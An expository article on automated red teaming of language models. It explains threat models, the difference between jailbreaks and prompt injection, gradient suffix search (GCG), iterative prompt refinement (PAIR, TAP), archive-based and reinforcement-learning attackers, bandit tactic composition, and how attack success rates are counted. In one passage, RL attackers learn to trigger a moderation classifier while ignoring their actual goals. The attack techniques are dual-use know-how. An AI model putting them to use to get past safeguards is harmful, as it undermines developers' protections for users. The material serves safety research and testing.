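# Automated Red Teaming as a Way to Study and Control AI Systems

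## What automated red teaming is and what it can claim to show

Red teaming is testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail. In automated red teaming, a program writes inputs, sends them to an AI system and checks the responses for failures. In many designs, it also uses the results to write better inputs. The program is often a language model, a system that produces text by predicting which words come next. Developers use automated red teaming to find faults before the public does. Researchers also use it to study why AI systems fail and how far people can control them.

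### From war games to language models

The term "red teaming" comes from the United States military. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the practice to Cold War simulations of the 1960s, in which planners tried to anticipate Soviet threats. From the early 1970s the US Navy ran a standing programme to find ways Soviet forces might put American missile submarines at risk. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) attributes the programme's longevity partly to the team's access to the details of what it was attacking. Organisers can vary this access from one exercise to another, as the report notes, and AI testers do so too.

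Computer security took up the idea once several users began to share one machine. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, recount how "tiger teams" tried to get past systems' controls, and how a US Air Force panel reported in 1972 that the teams had succeeded every time. Roger Schell, the officer who commissioned that panel, had watched owners spend millions of dollars trying to secure their systems without real success. Much later, Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia Red Team hacks all computer defenses* reported that the laboratory's own team had defeated 35 systems out of 35 in two years, counting workable mock attacks as well as actual intrusions.

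These teams relied on human ingenuity. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, handed the job to an optimisation procedure. They took an image x that a neural network f classified correctly, picked a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r to the pixels that would produce the wrong answer:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r inside its permitted range.

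An exact solution is hard to compute, so they approximated it, using the network's error as a guide. For every network they studied and every sample they tried, they found an altered image that the network got wrong and that a person could hardly tell from the original. They called these images adversarial examples.

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) applied automated search to a chatbot. One language model wrote half a million questions, the chatbot answered them, and a classifier scored each answer for offensiveness. The chatbot gave an offensive answer to 18,444 of the questions, or 3.7%. Earlier searches had tended to produce gibberish, but the researchers wanted failures that real users might meet, so the attacking model wrote ordinary sentences. Human testing also continued. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), from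 the AI company Anthropic, came with a public collection of 38,961 red-team attacks.

### One test from start to finish

Suppose a bicycle shop puts an assistant on its website. The developer built it on a language model and trained it never to name Northgate Bikes, a rival. The assistant is the *target* of the test.

The tester first writes a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources it has. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks similarly, by the attacker's goals, capabilities, access and knowledge. In this test, the attacker's goal is to get a reply that names the rival. It may type messages of up to 300 words into the chat window and may change nothing else on the site. It sees only the replies, which makes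 this a *black-box* test. In a *white-box* test, it would also have the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. The *budget* is 10,000 messages.

The *attacker* is a second language model, instructed to write plausible customer questions that could bring up other shops. The *judge* is a few lines of code that check each reply for the word "Northgate". Suppose the attacker's first thousand questions produce three hits, all from questions about where to find a part that the shop no longer stocks. The attacker gets those three as examples and writes a thousand similar questions, which produce forty hits. The loop continues until the budget runs out. Search methods differ mainly in how they turn a few hits into many.

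Someone then has to read the hits, because some are false alarms, such as a reply that gives the shop's own address on Northgate Road. The judge also misses replies that break the spirit of the rule, such as one that recommends "the big place behind the station". Classifiers that score meaning make odder mistakes. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), one of them gave a toxicity probability of 0.987 to a polite reply explaining that cats cannot be friends with humans.

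### Jailbreaks, injections and benchmarks

A *jailbreak* is a user's input that makes a model do what its developer trained it to refuse, such as a customer's message that gets the assistant to name the rival. A *prompt injection* is an instruction in material the model reads that diverts it from its user's task. For example, a customer asks for a summary of a helmet's reviews, and the assistant recommends Northgate Bikes because someone planted an instruction to do so in one of them. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in a prompt injection, so a tester needs a different threat model for each.

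Writers disagree about how to distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking. Willison (2024), who coined the term "prompt injection", objects to using it for jailbreaking. In his definitions, which *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an injection requires an application that combines a developer's trusted text with someone else's untrusted text, while a jailbreak attacks the safety filters inside the model. If the shop had put its rule only in written instructions sent with each customer's message, he would presumably count the customer's trick as an injection. NIST's earlier taxonomy, which Swaney (2024) summarises, would also count it as one, because it calls an injection "direct" when the user types the text and "indirect" otherwise. Anyone comparing two published injection rates should check who wrote the hostile text in each case.

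Red teaming also differs from a *benchmark*, which gives every model the same fixed list of inputs, because a red-team attacker reacts to the target. Recorded attacks can still be reused as a benchmark. A tester who replays Anthropic's 38,961 attacks on a new model gets a figure comparable with other models' figures, but learns nothing about weaknesses that only the new model has. *STAR* (2024) distinguishes red teaming from ordinary use by the intent to elicit bad behaviour. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) reports that most participants at its December 2024 workshop considered red teaming adversarial by nature, but that some practitioners disagree and many people use the term for any test of what a model can do.

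### The search problem

A target may answer the same message differently on different occasions, so each message has a probability of causing a violation. Let X be the set of inputs that the threat model allows, p(y | x) the probability that the target gives reply y to input x, and r(x, y) the judge's verdict, 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The probability of a violation given x is then

V(x) = Σ p(y | x) · r(x, y), summed over all replies y,

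and the attacker's problem is to find the x in X that makes V(x) as large as possible.

The average failure rate in ordinary use is a separate quantity, A = Σ D(x) · V(x), where D(x) is the share of real customers' messages that read exactly x and the sum runs over all messages. As long as those messages belong to X, A cannot exceed the largest V(x), and it can be smaller by many orders of magnitude. For example, a message that draws out the rival's name nine times in ten, but that only one customer in ten million would type, adds less than one ten-millionth to A. The shop could read its chat logs for years without seeing that message, while an attacker who has found it can use it every day and tell others.

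Szegedy and colleagues measured a gap of this kind. On one small network that read handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1) caused no errors, while changes chosen by the search, with an average size of only 0.058, caused errors on every image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, accordingly described adversarial perturbations as "intentionally worst-case".

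The chatbot experiment shows the same thing in language. After Perez and colleagues trained the attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each question that drew an offensive reply, its success rate rose from 3.7% to over 40%. The chatbot stayed the same, so the increase came from the change in questions. A model wrote the questions in both cases, so neither figure is the rate at which ordinary users would have met offensive replies. The training also made the questions less varied. Of those behind the higher figure, 78% contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had found one line of questioning that worked and kept to it. A search that only maximises V(x) can return the same failure thousands of times. A developer who wants a list of faults needs *coverage*, the share of the system's real failures that the search finds, and so has to reward variety as well.

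### Four claims and their evidence

People draw at least four kinds of conclusion from a red-team test, and the forty hits on the bicycle shop's assistant support some much better than others.

An *existence claim* states that a failure can occur. Red teaming supports this kind of claim best, because one transcript is enough to establish it, provided that the reply really names the rival shop and the message was within the rules of the threat model.

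A *rate claim* states how often the failure occurs in a specified population of messages. Forty hits in a thousand messages is a rate for that attacker at that stage of its search. To estimate the rate among customers, the developer would have to count violations in a random sample of real customer messages. If a sample of 3,000 produced no violations, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence that the rate in that traffic was below about one in a thousand. This bound would not apply to a determined attacker, because an attacker does not draw messages at random from that traffic.

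A *causal claim* states what produces the failure. The hits cluster around discontinued parts, and the developer suspects an old supplier page in the training material that lists Northgate as a stockist. The cluster alone doesn't establish that the page is the cause. To test this, the developer could train a second copy of the assistant without that page, keep everything else the same and send both copies the same attacks. If the second copy produced far fewer hits than the first, and the difference was larger than the usual variation between training runs, that would be evidence that the page was responsible. CSET suggests a similar comparison for safeguards, in which testers attack a model both with and without its guardrails to see whether they work.

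A *control claim* is a claim that a change prevents the failure, even under new attacks. If the developer deletes the page and the forty old messages stop working, that shows only that the change stops those forty messages. To support the control claim, the developer has to search again for attacks on the changed assistant, with at least the old budget and an attacker free to adapt to the change. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, serious attempts by tiger teams seemed always to succeed, even after owners had paid for expensive patches to the holes that earlier teams had found. The developer also has to check that the assistant still answers ordinary customers' questions, since an assistant that refused to discuss anything would withstand every attack.

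### Why a failed search proves little

Now suppose the judge finds no violations across all 10,000 messages. The assistant may be sound, but it is also possible that the attacker was weak, the judge missed paraphrases, or the threat model left out the route a real adversary would take. The test can also miss a violation by chance. If a message causes a violation once in a thousand tries and the attacker sends it once, it will almost certainly look harmless.

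The underlying difficulty is the size of X. A model that reads text in units from a vocabulary of 50,000 can receive about 10⁹⁴ different messages of just twenty units, and no budget could test more than a negligible fraction of them. The search therefore has to guess where failures lie. The highest V(x) it finds, once repeated trials have confirmed it, is only a lower bound on the true maximum. Perez and colleagues similarly wrote that if no test case elicits harmful behaviour, that is evidence of low risk on the distribution of cases tested.

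How much a clean result shows depends on how likely the search was to find a failure if one existed. According to the Defense Science Board, one way military red teams go wrong is by reproducing their own side's thinking instead of the adversary's. Automated tests may have a similar problem. In the 2022 chatbot experiment, the attacker and the target were the same underlying model, and the judge was a smaller, related model. The researchers acknowledged that biases in the attacking model limit the variety of its questions and that a flawed judge can miss whole categories of failure.

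Two methods get around the asymmetry. If the shop replaced free text with a menu of forty buttons, a tester could press every button many times and put a tight bound on each V(x). For larger input sets the alternative is proof, which Schell turned to in the 1970s. He argued that an evaluator with a mathematical model of security only has to verify that the system implements the model, rather than go through the nearly endless list of possible break-ins. Verification turned out to be slow, and one university project stopped after verifying 35 to 40 per cent of a small operating-system core. A proof also covers only what the model describes. For example, a program with top-secret clearance could signal to an uncleared one by opening a shared file for reading, because the system refused other programs' attempts to write to the file while it was open. The standard security model of the time did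 not treat this as a transfer of information.

### Whose control

*Controllability* is how far a stated party can bring a system to a chosen behaviour, and keep it there, by stated means. The definition names a party because a red-team test always involves two. The shop's developer acts through training, written instructions and filters, and wants V(x) close to zero for every x in X. The attacker acts through the message alone and needs a single x for which V(x) is high. A successful attack is therefore evidence about both: the attacker can steer the assistant to that reply, and the developer's means have failed to rule it out. (Perez and colleagues use "controllable" for something else, the ease with which a tester can direct the attacking model by prompting it. Control theory has a stricter mathematical sense, which concerns the outputs that some input can reach.)

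The developer still needs an assistant that inputs can steer. Customers use the same channel as the attacker when they ask for a cheaper lock or a red frame, and the assistant is useful only because their messages change what it does. The developer wants messages to be able to draw out any permitted reply but no others, which is harder to achieve than making the assistant insensitive to all input.

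The developer can also add safeguards outside the model, such as a filter that blocks every reply containing "Northgate". The developer could prove that this brings V(x) to zero for the judge in the example, whatever the model does. But the filter would also keep customers from getting the shop's street address. And an attacker could still ask for the name with a hyphen between the letters, which both the filter and the judge would miss.

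## How attacks are generated automatically

An attacking program can't try every message the bicycle shop's assistant might receive, so it needs some signal for choosing the next one. If it has the model's weights, it can calculate which changes to a message look promising. If it sees only the replies, it can use a second model to revise each failed attempt, build on a stored collection of attacks that worked before, train on its own successes, or learn which known tactics work against this target. Each signal makes the search more likely to find some failures than others.

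### Gradient-guided token search

A language model reads text as *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used these probabilities to measure how close a failed attack came to working. Its method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds a short run of tokens to the end of a fixed request and changes this suffix one token at a time.

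The attacker first chooses a target text t, the words it wants the model to write. The *loss* of an input x is

L(x) = −log p(t | x) = −Σ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁), summed over the tokens of t.

The loss is zero if the model is certain to write the target, and it grows as the target becomes less likely. The loss is more informative than a judge's yes or no. Two messages may both fail to make the model mention Northgate, but if one has raised the name's probability from one in a million to one in fifty, its loss is lower.

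Zou and colleagues targeted only the opening of a compliant answer, including a restatement of the request. They reasoned that a model that had begun to comply would probably continue. Targeting only an agreeable first word was riskier, because a suffix could produce that word by changing the request to one for a joke.

With a 20-token suffix and a vocabulary of 50,000, the attacker has about a million possible swaps at each step, which is too many to run. GCG therefore estimates their effects. Inside the model each token becomes a list of numbers, its *embedding*. The *gradient* g at one position is the slope of the loss there, that is, how fast the loss changes as each number in the embedding changes. If token b, with embedding e_b, replaces token a, with embedding e_a, then

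L(after) ≈ L(before) + g · (e_b − e_a).

One backward calculation through the network gives g at every position, and simple arithmetic then scores all million swaps.

In a toy example, a model has a vocabulary of four words, each with an embedding of two numbers. The attacker can change one word in a customer's message, currently "red", and the target text is "Northgate". The model gives the target a probability of 2%, so the loss is −ln(0.02) = 3.91. If the gradient g is (−2, 1), the estimated change in the loss from replacing "red" with "parts" is −2 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.2 = −1.2.

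| Word in the slot | Embedding | Estimated change | Estimated loss | Real loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red (current) | (0.2, 0.1) | 0 | 3.91 | 3.91 |
| shop | (0.6, −0.5) | −1.4 | 2.51 | 4.07 |
| parts | (0.9, 0.3) | −1.2 | 2.71 | 3.00 |
| blue | (0.1, 0.2) | +0.3 | 4.21 | not run |

The estimate rules out "blue" and ranks "shop" first. The attacker then runs the model on the two promising words, "shop" and "parts". "Shop" lowers the probability of "Northgate" to 1.7%, while "parts" raises it to 5%, so GCG keeps "parts". The estimate was wrong about "shop" because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to the current embedding, while a swap replaces that embedding with a different one. This is why GCG re-tests promising words on the real loss.

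In their experiments, Zou and colleagues shortlisted 256 tokens for each of 20 positions, drew 512 swaps at random from the shortlist, ran the model on all of them and kept the best. They repeated this for 500 steps, a total of 256,000 runs of the model. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, is nearly identical to their method, GCG, but picks one position at each step before testing any swaps. With the same number of runs, GCG made the open model Vicuna-7B produce an exact harmful string in 88% of cases, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt.

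The attacker needs the weights only for the search. To find suffixes that worked more widely, the researchers minimised the total loss over 25 requests on several open models. They then tried the suffixes on commercial models whose weights they did not have. This tested *transfer*, the success of an attack on a model other than the one it was developed on. Of 388 test requests, at least one suffix worked for 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2, all 2023 models. In one run, transfer improved during the first half of the search and then declined, apparently because the suffix fitted the open models too closely.

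GCG looks only for failures that the attacker can write out in advance. For example, a search for the word "Northgate" could miss that the assistant would recommend "the big place behind the station". The suffixes GCG finds are good evidence about the largest V(x) in the input set, but they tend to be gibberish, so the shop learns very little from them about what a customer might type.

### Attackers that revise a prompt after each reply

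*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced *Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement* (PAIR), which does not need access to the target's weights. An attacking model writes a prompt to achieve a given goal, the target replies, and a judge scores the reply. If the attack fails, the attacking model receives the prompt, reply and score, writes a short assessment of its progress and tries again. Against the shop's assistant, the attacking model might ask for a discontinued brake lever, be told that the assistant cannot recommend other retailers, and then ask which stockists the lever's manufacturer lists.

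The attacker keeps the whole history of its attempts, while the target receives each prompt in a new conversation. For each goal, Chao and colleagues ran 30 such searches in parallel with at most three attempts each, for a maximum of 90 messages. They found that many short searches generally worked better than a few long ones.

PAIR succeeded on 88% of 100 harmful requests against Vicuna-13B, 73% against Gemini-Pro, 51% against GPT-3.5 and 48% against GPT-4. It used 10 to 33 messages per success against these four models, and an attack on Vicuna cost less than three cents on average. But it succeeded on only 4% of the requests against Llama-2, 3% against Claude 1 and none against Claude 2.

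Under the same judge, GCG had a success rate of 56% on Vicuna and 2% on Llama-2, using about 256,000 queries per request. Zou and colleagues had reported 56% for GCG on a Llama-2 model of the same size, but they used their own requests and their own test of success. Results for one method on one model can differ this much between papers, so figures from different papers are a poor basis for ranking methods.

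Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), by Mehrotra and colleagues, turns the single line of revisions into a tree. The attacker writes several revisions of each prompt, and the system drops those that no longer pursue the goal and continues from the highest-scoring ones. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces figures from another paper in which TAP scored 62.5% and PAIR 52.5% on the open model Mistral-7B. On Llama-3-70B, TAP scored 24.4% and PAIR 21.5%. Branching seems to have helped, though not by much on the harder target.

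Both methods depend on what the attacking model would generate. PAIR also stops at its first successful attack, so it can show that a goal is reachable but not how many separate routes lead there. A developer who closes one route may leave the others open. Someone also has to supply the goals. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) object in *Rainbow Teaming* that this makes the human effort grow in proportion to the number of attacks wanted.

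### Archives of different successes

Samvelyan and colleagues instead keep a grid of attacks and try to fill every cell. For the shop, the rows might be topics (parts, repairs, prices, directions) and the columns the customer's manner (hurried, chatty, confused). Each cell holds the best attack found so far for one combination, so a successful attack about parts from a hurried customer can't displace a weaker one about directions from a confused customer.

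The idea comes from MAP-Elites, an evolutionary search algorithm from 2015. In its standard form, as described in *RainbowPlus* (2025), the program picks a stored solution at random, changes it, measures the quality of the result and works out which cell it belongs to. Rainbow Teaming instead chooses the cell first, favouring cells whose current attacks are weak. A language model, called the mutator, then rewrites a stored attack to fit that cell, changing one feature at a time. The program discards the new attack if it is too similar to the stored one and otherwise sends it to the target.

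The judge then compares the target's reply with the reply to the attack already in the cell, and the program keeps whichever attack drew the worse reply. Samvelyan and colleagues preferred comparisons to scores because once an attack has the maximum score, the program cannot detect a better one. They also had the judge vote several times and swapped the order of the two attacks, since language models can be biased towards whichever comes first.

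The main experiment used a grid of 100 cells, one for each combination of ten kinds of risk and ten styles of attack. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the stored attacks worked against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% worked against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. GPT-4 decided what counted as unsafe. These percentages cover only the attacks in the final archive, after the search had discarded weaker attempts, so they aren't comparable with PAIR's figures.

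The researchers also tested whether the archive helped. One version ignored past attacks and wrote each new one from scratch. Another revised attacks only within their own cells. Both did worse than the full method against Llama 2-chat 7B, which is good evidence that a successful attack in one category can help produce successful attacks in others.

Rainbow Teaming needs only the target's replies, but each round requires two rewrites and several judge votes, and the experiments used a 70-billion-parameter model for both rewriting and judging. The larger weakness is that people choose the grid's rows and columns in advance. If nobody lists the customer's language as a feature, nothing directs the search to try Welsh. Each cell also keeps only one attack, so two unrelated faults in the same cell will look like one.

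### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), a program changes the attacking model's own weights so that attacks which earned a high reward become more likely. Let π(x) be the probability that the attacker writes message x, and V(x), as before, the probability that x causes a violation. If the reward is success alone, training tries to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(x) · V(x).

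An attacker's overall success rate is a weighted average of the success rates of its messages, so no mixture of messages can beat the best single message. Suppose a question about parts gets the rival's name 90% of the time and a question about directions gets it 85% of the time. An attacker that divides its messages equally between them succeeds 87.5% of the time, which is less than if it asked only about parts. Training therefore eliminates the directions question, although the developer needs to know about both. Even if the two worked equally well, the reward would not favour keeping both, and training would strengthen whichever one happened to succeed first. The attacker that Perez and colleagues trained, with its "invisible" questions, had partly narrowed in this way.

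Most designs add a penalty, with weight β, for drifting away from the model's original way of writing, which keeps the attacks in normal language. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Zhang-Wei Hong and colleagues found that raising β made the attacks more varied but less successful, and that no value they tried made them both varied and successful. They also pointed out that neither the reward nor the penalty gives the attacker any reason to try something new, because a question earns the same amount however often it is repeated.

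Their attacker maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β · (drift) + λ₀ · (randomness) + λ₁ · (new wording) + λ₂ · (new meaning),

where r is the judge's score for reply y. To measure new wording, the program looks for runs of words that the message shares with earlier ones. To measure new meaning, it compares their embeddings. If novelty is worth up to 0.2 points, a fresh question about directions earns 0.85 + 0.20 = 1.05, while the worn-out question about parts earns 0.90. As the directions question wears out in turn, the attacker has a reason to look for a third.

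Hong and colleagues trained an ordinary RL attacker with a much higher sampling temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random. Its attacks were still less varied than those of the novelty-seeking attacker. Raising the temperature does not steer an attacker away from attacks it has already tried.

The novelty rewards did not make the attacker less successful, at least in these experiments. Against two models trained to follow instructions, GPT2-alpaca and Dolly-v2-7B, the attacker succeeded more often and its attacks were more varied. The researchers suggest that successful attacks against these models were hard to find, so better exploration helped the attacker find more of them.

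They also used an attacker with only 137 million parameters to find 196 prompts that drew replies scored as toxic from LLaMA2-7b-chat, which had a reported toxicity rate of 0% on a fixed set of prompts. That count is probably too high, because several of the published replies look as harmless as the one about cats. An attacker trained on a classifier's scores will learn to trigger the classifier's mistakes as well as the target's.

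In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) created much of the variety in their attacks before training the attacker. They first had a language model write a long list of goals, each with an example attack and a yes-or-no question for grading the reply. The examples were varied but rarely worked. They then used RL to train an attacker to achieve whichever goal it received while staying fairly close to the example.

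The attacker still reused the same few styles, so the researchers let it make several attacks in a row on each goal and rewarded it for differing from its earlier attempts. They compared attacks using embeddings, which capture both goal and style. To isolate the style, they identified the directions in the embedding space that represented the goals and removed them from each attack's embedding before comparing. They also penalised length, because the attacker could otherwise look original by adding irrelevant text. They multiplied the rewards so that high scores on some could not make up for a score near zero on another.

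One study compared six attackers on GPT-4 Turbo, with three training runs for each RL method. Its variety score is higher when the attacks' embeddings lie further apart.

| Attacker | Success rate | Variety overall | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, shown one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| RL, rewarded for success | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| RL with novelty rewards | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
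| RL with generated goals | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Generated goals, attacks in sequence | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Attacks in sequence, rewarded for new style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The untrained attacker and the one rewarded only for success show the trade-off between success and variety most clearly. Using generated goals restored much of the lost variety and reduced success only modestly. The attacker trained with novelty rewards did less well here than in the experiments of Hong and colleagues, but its success rate varied by 42 points either way between runs, so the comparison is weak. The researchers also judged its attacks to be more alike than their variety score suggested.

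For generated goals, the success column counts any reply that OpenAI's general moderation classifier flagged, even if it missed the particular goal. When Beutel and colleagues counted only replies that achieved the goal, the success rate fell to 15% for the attacker that made one attempt and 3% for those that attacked in sequence. The attackers had mostly learned to trigger the classifier and ignore their instructions. Other tests suggested that the variety came more from the reward for staying near the example than from the goal-specific grading.

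The same method worked better for prompt injection. No general classifier can tell whether a prompt injection succeeded, and success was measured only by each goal's own question. The goals were mostly harmless, such as getting a certain phrase into the answer. Success rose from 2% without training to 42% with attacks generated in sequence. Overall variety fell slightly, from 0.23 to 0.20, and variety of style fell further, from 0.78 to 0.50.

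During training, an RL attacker needs the target's replies and a judge that can score them. The attacker tends to miss failures that the judge doesn't reward, and it can keep producing common failures it has already found instead of finding rare ones. Training is also unstable. Beutel and colleagues reported large differences between runs and sensitivity to small choices in reward design.

### Learning which tactics to combine

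By 2026 researchers had large public collections of attacks to draw on. Zymet and colleagues at the bank Capital One started from 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics that an earlier project, WildTeaming, had gathered. There are more than eight trillion ways to combine one request with two tactics. WildTeaming picks combinations at random and has an attacking model turn each into a prompt. Their method, Adaptive Instruction Composition, uses the results of earlier attempts to learn which combinations to pick.

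It does so with a *bandit*, an algorithm for choosing repeatedly among options whose rewards are unknown. On each trial, the program draws 500 combinations at random, and a small neural network estimates how likely each is to succeed and how uncertain that estimate is. The program then draws a random score for each combination from a bell curve centered on the estimate, with a spread equal to its uncertainty, and tries the combination with the highest score. If one combination has an estimate of 0.30 with a spread of 0.05, and another has 0.20 with a spread of 0.20, the second will score higher than the first about 31% of the time. The program therefore mostly tries combinations with high estimates, but continues to try some whose estimates are uncertain.

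After each trial, the program updates the network with the judge's verdict. It also bars successful combinations from being reused, so the network has to learn what they have in common and can't just repeat one. Because the network works from embeddings of the requests and tactics, a success with one tactic raises its estimates for similar tactics.

One setting controls the spread of the bell curves, and so how much the system explores. In 10,000 trials against Llama-3-70B, random combination succeeded 876 times, a cautious bandit that explored widely succeeded 1,552 times, and an aggressive one succeeded 4,500 times. But the cautious bandit's successes covered 1,321 different harmful requests, while the aggressive one's covered 1,052. The cautious setting would therefore be better for a developer who wants to know which requests need attention, and the aggressive one for a developer who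 wants many examples of a known weakness.

Each experiment took 70 to 120 hours of graphics-processor time. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, Zymet and colleagues report success on 93.4% of requests against Llama-3-70B, with up to 150 attempts per request, compared with 24.4% for both TAP and Rainbow Teaming. The gap doesn't show how the methods would compare on equal terms, because the other methods' figures come from an earlier paper and the bandit had already had 10,000 practice trials against the same target. The system recombines what people have already collected, so it probably won't produce kinds of attack that are missing from its library.

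### Agents that rewrite the attack program

In all these methods, people write the search procedure and the program searches for prompts. *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) also lets a coding agent, Claude Code, change the procedure by editing a single program that generates attacks. A fixed testing program runs the edited program against the targets for five minutes, and three judges from different companies vote on each reply. The agent receives a score and details of what worked on which target. Success makes up 60% of the score, and variety, novelty, the range of harms and the number of targets breached make up 10% each. The agent keeps the edit if the score rises, and otherwise goes back to the previous version and tries something else.

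The most useful experiment varied only what the agent was allowed to edit. Over 30 rounds against GPT-4.1, an agent that could adjust only numbers, such as how often to use each tactic, averaged 46% success in the later rounds. An agent that could also add new written tactics averaged 64%, and one that could rewrite the whole program averaged 79%. The starting program, judges and number of rounds were the same, so the result is evidence that the freedom to rewrite the program increased success. However, the experiment tested only one target, and the researchers note that the result might differ on better-defended models.

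Running the full system twice cost $116 and took about 15 hours in total. After developing attacks on four moderately defended models, Gautam and colleagues selected 200 successful prompts and sent them to five models they had not used in the search. The prompts succeeded 40.0% of the time on average, compared with 23.0% for the best existing collection. Success rates ranged from 88% on GPT-4.1-mini, a close relative of one of the development targets, to 3% on GPT-5.2.

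In the other run, the agent attacked two better-defended models, GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. Its prompts succeeded 12.2% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 26.8% on o4-mini, compared with 1.4% and 11.0% for the best existing collections. Because the agent had tuned its prompts on both models, their 8.5% success rate on GPT-5.2 is a fairer measure.

The starting tactics stalled at 1–2% success against the two harder targets. The agent then built one tactic around a cipher and another around a long series of examples, and these two produced 97% of the run's successful attacks. The search ended up relying on very few ideas, even though its score included variety, novelty and breadth. It is unclear how far the agent invented the two tactics itself, because its standing instructions included a list of techniques and hints about attacking frontier models.

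### A red-team model for unfamiliar goals

A developer who has just thought of a new kind of failure may have neither past attacks nor a reliable judge for it. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA, describes an attacker trained for this situation. The attacker takes a plain-language description of the goal, which a large model turns into specific examples, ways of disguising the request and a marking scheme. The researchers used these to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning on one set of goals, and held back another set for testing.

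On the training goals, the chosen version succeeded 85% of the time, up from 33.9% before training. On unseen goals, it succeeded 29.4% of the time, up from 20.9%. A version trained against a different target reached 37.8% on unseen goals. Some skill carried over, but most of the improvement seems to have been specific to the training goals. The comparison is imperfect because a language model judged success on the training goals, while programmed detectors judged it on the unseen ones. Every attacker scored zero on some unseen goals because the large model had changed the goal so much while writing its examples that the detector tested for something else.

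On average, the untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied than those of the best trained versions. Among the trained versions, however, the more successful ones also tended to produce more varied attacks. When Padmakumar and colleagues added a reward for variety, some runs improved in both success and variety, while others became very poor attackers.

### The five families compared

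The costs in this table come from particular experiments, with different targets and judges, and indicate scale only.

| Family | Access needed | Signal it follows | Reported cost | Failures it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided token search (GCG) | Weights of the target, or of a similar model for transfer | Probability of a chosen target text | About 256,000 model runs per attack | Failures nobody wrote out in advance; natural wording |
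| Revision after each reply (PAIR, TAP) | Replies only | The last reply and the judge's mark | At most 90 messages per goal for PAIR | Further routes to the same goal; ideas the attacking model lacks |
| Archive of successes (Rainbow Teaming) | Replies only | Comparison with the best attack in the same cell | 2,000 rounds for 100 cells | Features absent from the grid; second faults within a cell |
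| Reinforcement learning | Replies and a judge during training | Reward for success, often with novelty or goal-specific rewards | A training run, with 5,000 goals in Beutel and colleagues' jailbreak test | Rare failures; anything the judge does not reward |
| Learned tactics, rewritten programs and general attackers (2026) | Replies only, plus a tactic library, a coding agent or a training run | Past results by tactic, by program version or by goal | 70–120 processor-hours per bandit experiment; $116 for two AutoRISE runs | Tactics outside the library; less-used ideas once a few work; many unfamiliar goals |

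## How success is measured and when results can be compared

An attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of opportunities, and researchers count both in different ways. For example, Rainbow Teaming reports the percentage of stored attacks that succeed, while PAIR reports the percentage of goals achieved.

### One log, several rates

Suppose the bicycle shop now forbids its assistant to name any of 100 rival shops, and getting it to name a particular rival counts as one goal. A tester has ten tactics, such as asking about a discontinued part or asking for directions, and tries each tactic once on every goal. Of the 1,000 attempts, 90 succeed. The best tactic works for 30 rivals, the next best for 20, and each of the other eight for 5. More than one tactic works for some rivals, so the 90 successes cover only 45 rivals.

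| Counting rule | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Per attempt | 90 of 1,000 attempts | 9% |
| Best single tactic | 30 of 100 goals | 30% |
| Per goal, by any tactic | 45 of 100 goals | 45% |

If sᵢⱼ is 1 when tactic j succeeds on goal i and 0 otherwise, the three rates are

per attempt = (1/1000) Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

best tactic = maxⱼ (1/100) Σᵢ sᵢⱼ

per goal = (1/100) Σᵢ maxⱼ sᵢⱼ.

In any log of this shape, the average tactic's success rate is at most the best tactic's, which is at most the share of goals reached by at least one tactic. An average cannot exceed the highest value in it, and every goal the best tactic reaches also counts towards that share.

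The per-attempt rate shows how many messages it takes on average to get one success, here about eleven. The best-tactic rate is closer to what someone could achieve by copying a single trick from a forum. The per-goal rate measures the share of forbidden goals a persistent attacker can achieve, and it rises with the number of tries allowed. The best-tactic rate is also a little inflated, because the tester chose the tactic after seeing how it did on these same 100 goals. The tactic would probably do worse on 100 new ones.

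In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that published definitions of the success rate are often ambiguous. For example, one paper used "Top-1" for the per-goal rule and another used it for the best-tactic rule.

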